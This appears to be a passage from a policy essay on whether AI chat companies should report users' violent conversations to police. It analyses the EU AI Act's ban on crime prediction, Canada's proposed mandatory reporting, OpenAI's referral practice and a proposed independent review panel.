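Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, is a difficult case for critics who say that Prevent reports too many people. Staff had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case. An official review found that they had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology. He was dangerous because he was fascinated by violence. A system that looks for radical opinions can therefore report a harmless student like B and still miss a killer with no clear ideology.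 This is a practical reason, in addition to the legal one, to keep beliefs out of the criteria.

Chat referrals would probably work less well than Prevent. A teacher knows a pupil, can ask what an essay meant and can see whether the pupil has friends. A company's reviewer knows only what the user typed, and is often in a different country from the user. Prevent can also offer help before anything worse happens, whereas OpenAI's referrals go to the police.

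### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based *solely* on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics, and bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they actually did.

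The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police who have found a suspect's bomb materials may use AI to help analyse the suspect's messages.

A flag on B could meet the main conditions of the ban. A system that automatically evaluates three weeks of B's messages is profiling B, and a label such as "may commit violence" predicts a crime. The company would reply that it is judging what B wrote, not B's personality, so its assessment is not based solely on profiling. That reply is convincing when the messages contain a threat or describe buying a weapon, which investigators can verify, but weak when they contain only opinions, because an opinion is not a fact linked to a crime.

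Adding a reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the human assessment has to be meaningful and rest on such facts. A reviewer who reads B's opinions and agrees with the classifier adds a second judgment but no new fact. The exception also describes people who already have facts and then use AI, whereas in a chat service the classifier usually raises the suspicion and a person looks for facts afterwards.

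It is harder to tell whether the ban applies to companies at all. The text of the Act does not limit it to the police. The guidelines say it covers private companies when they act on behalf of law enforcement, or when the law requires them to assess people's risk of committing particular crimes, as banks must do for money laundering. They exclude a company that profiles customers in its ordinary business to protect its own interests, where the risk of crime is only incidental.

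A chat company that looks for spam and happens to find a threat fits that last description. It is harder to call the discovery incidental when the company has built a classifier to find future attackers and has a procedure for sending their names to the police. No court has ruled on this. A law that required companies to predict violence would make the ban more likely to apply. An EU country that copied the idea would therefore have to limit the duty to verifiable facts, such as threats and purchases.

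If the facts exist, police may use AI to assess the risk that someone will offend, but the Act classifies such systems as high-risk.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence

The case for mandatory reporting is that a private company should not decide alone which threats the public hears about. In June 2025 a company's managers made that decision under a policy they had written and could change. A legal duty to report would apply the same rule to every company, and users would know in advance which chats must be reported. As a precedent, Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. But a chat about violence may point to a crime that never happens, while an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, and a company can often identify it by matching it with a known file.

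Penalizing companies only for the cases they fail to report would also encourage them to report nearly everything. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would require companies to "surveil and disclose" private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with the Charter. It adds that reporting is a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, and that it diverts attention from how companies design their products.

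A narrow threshold would reduce these problems. The law could require a report only when a user expresses a serious intention to kill or injure someone and there is supporting evidence, such as a named target, a weapon or a date. B would be safe, the police would receive fewer worthless reports, and reviewers would have less reason to interpret a user's politics. But the rule would probably have missed Van Rootselaar in June 2025, judging by OpenAI's account of the chats, and it would sometimes miss other dangerous users. A broad threshold would lead to many visits by armed officers to people who were writing fiction.

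Independent review is meant for the cases between the two. When a chat is alarming but contains no plan, the company could send it, without the user's name, to a small panel with experience in threat assessment, mental health and human rights. The panel could recommend no action, an offer of help or a referral, and the company would reveal the name only for a referral. OpenAI already consults outside experts, but it chooses them and makes the final decision. The caseload seems manageable, since OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, though it presumably considered and rejected more cases than it referred.

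A panel would be too slow for a user who says the attack is tonight, so companies would still need to call the police directly in an emergency. The panel could also make mistakes, as the police did with Rudakubana. Its main advantage over the present system is that somebody outside the company could check for them. An auditor could sample the cases the panel referred and those it dismissed, and find out from the police what happened next. Bill C-34 would require companies to count their notifications but not to find out how many were justified, so Parliament wouldn't learn whether any of the people reported were dangerous.

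If a government appointed the panel, the panel's decisions would be acts of the state, so the absolute protection of thought would fully apply to them. The panel could consider B's threats, purchases and plans, but could not penalise B for B's opinions.
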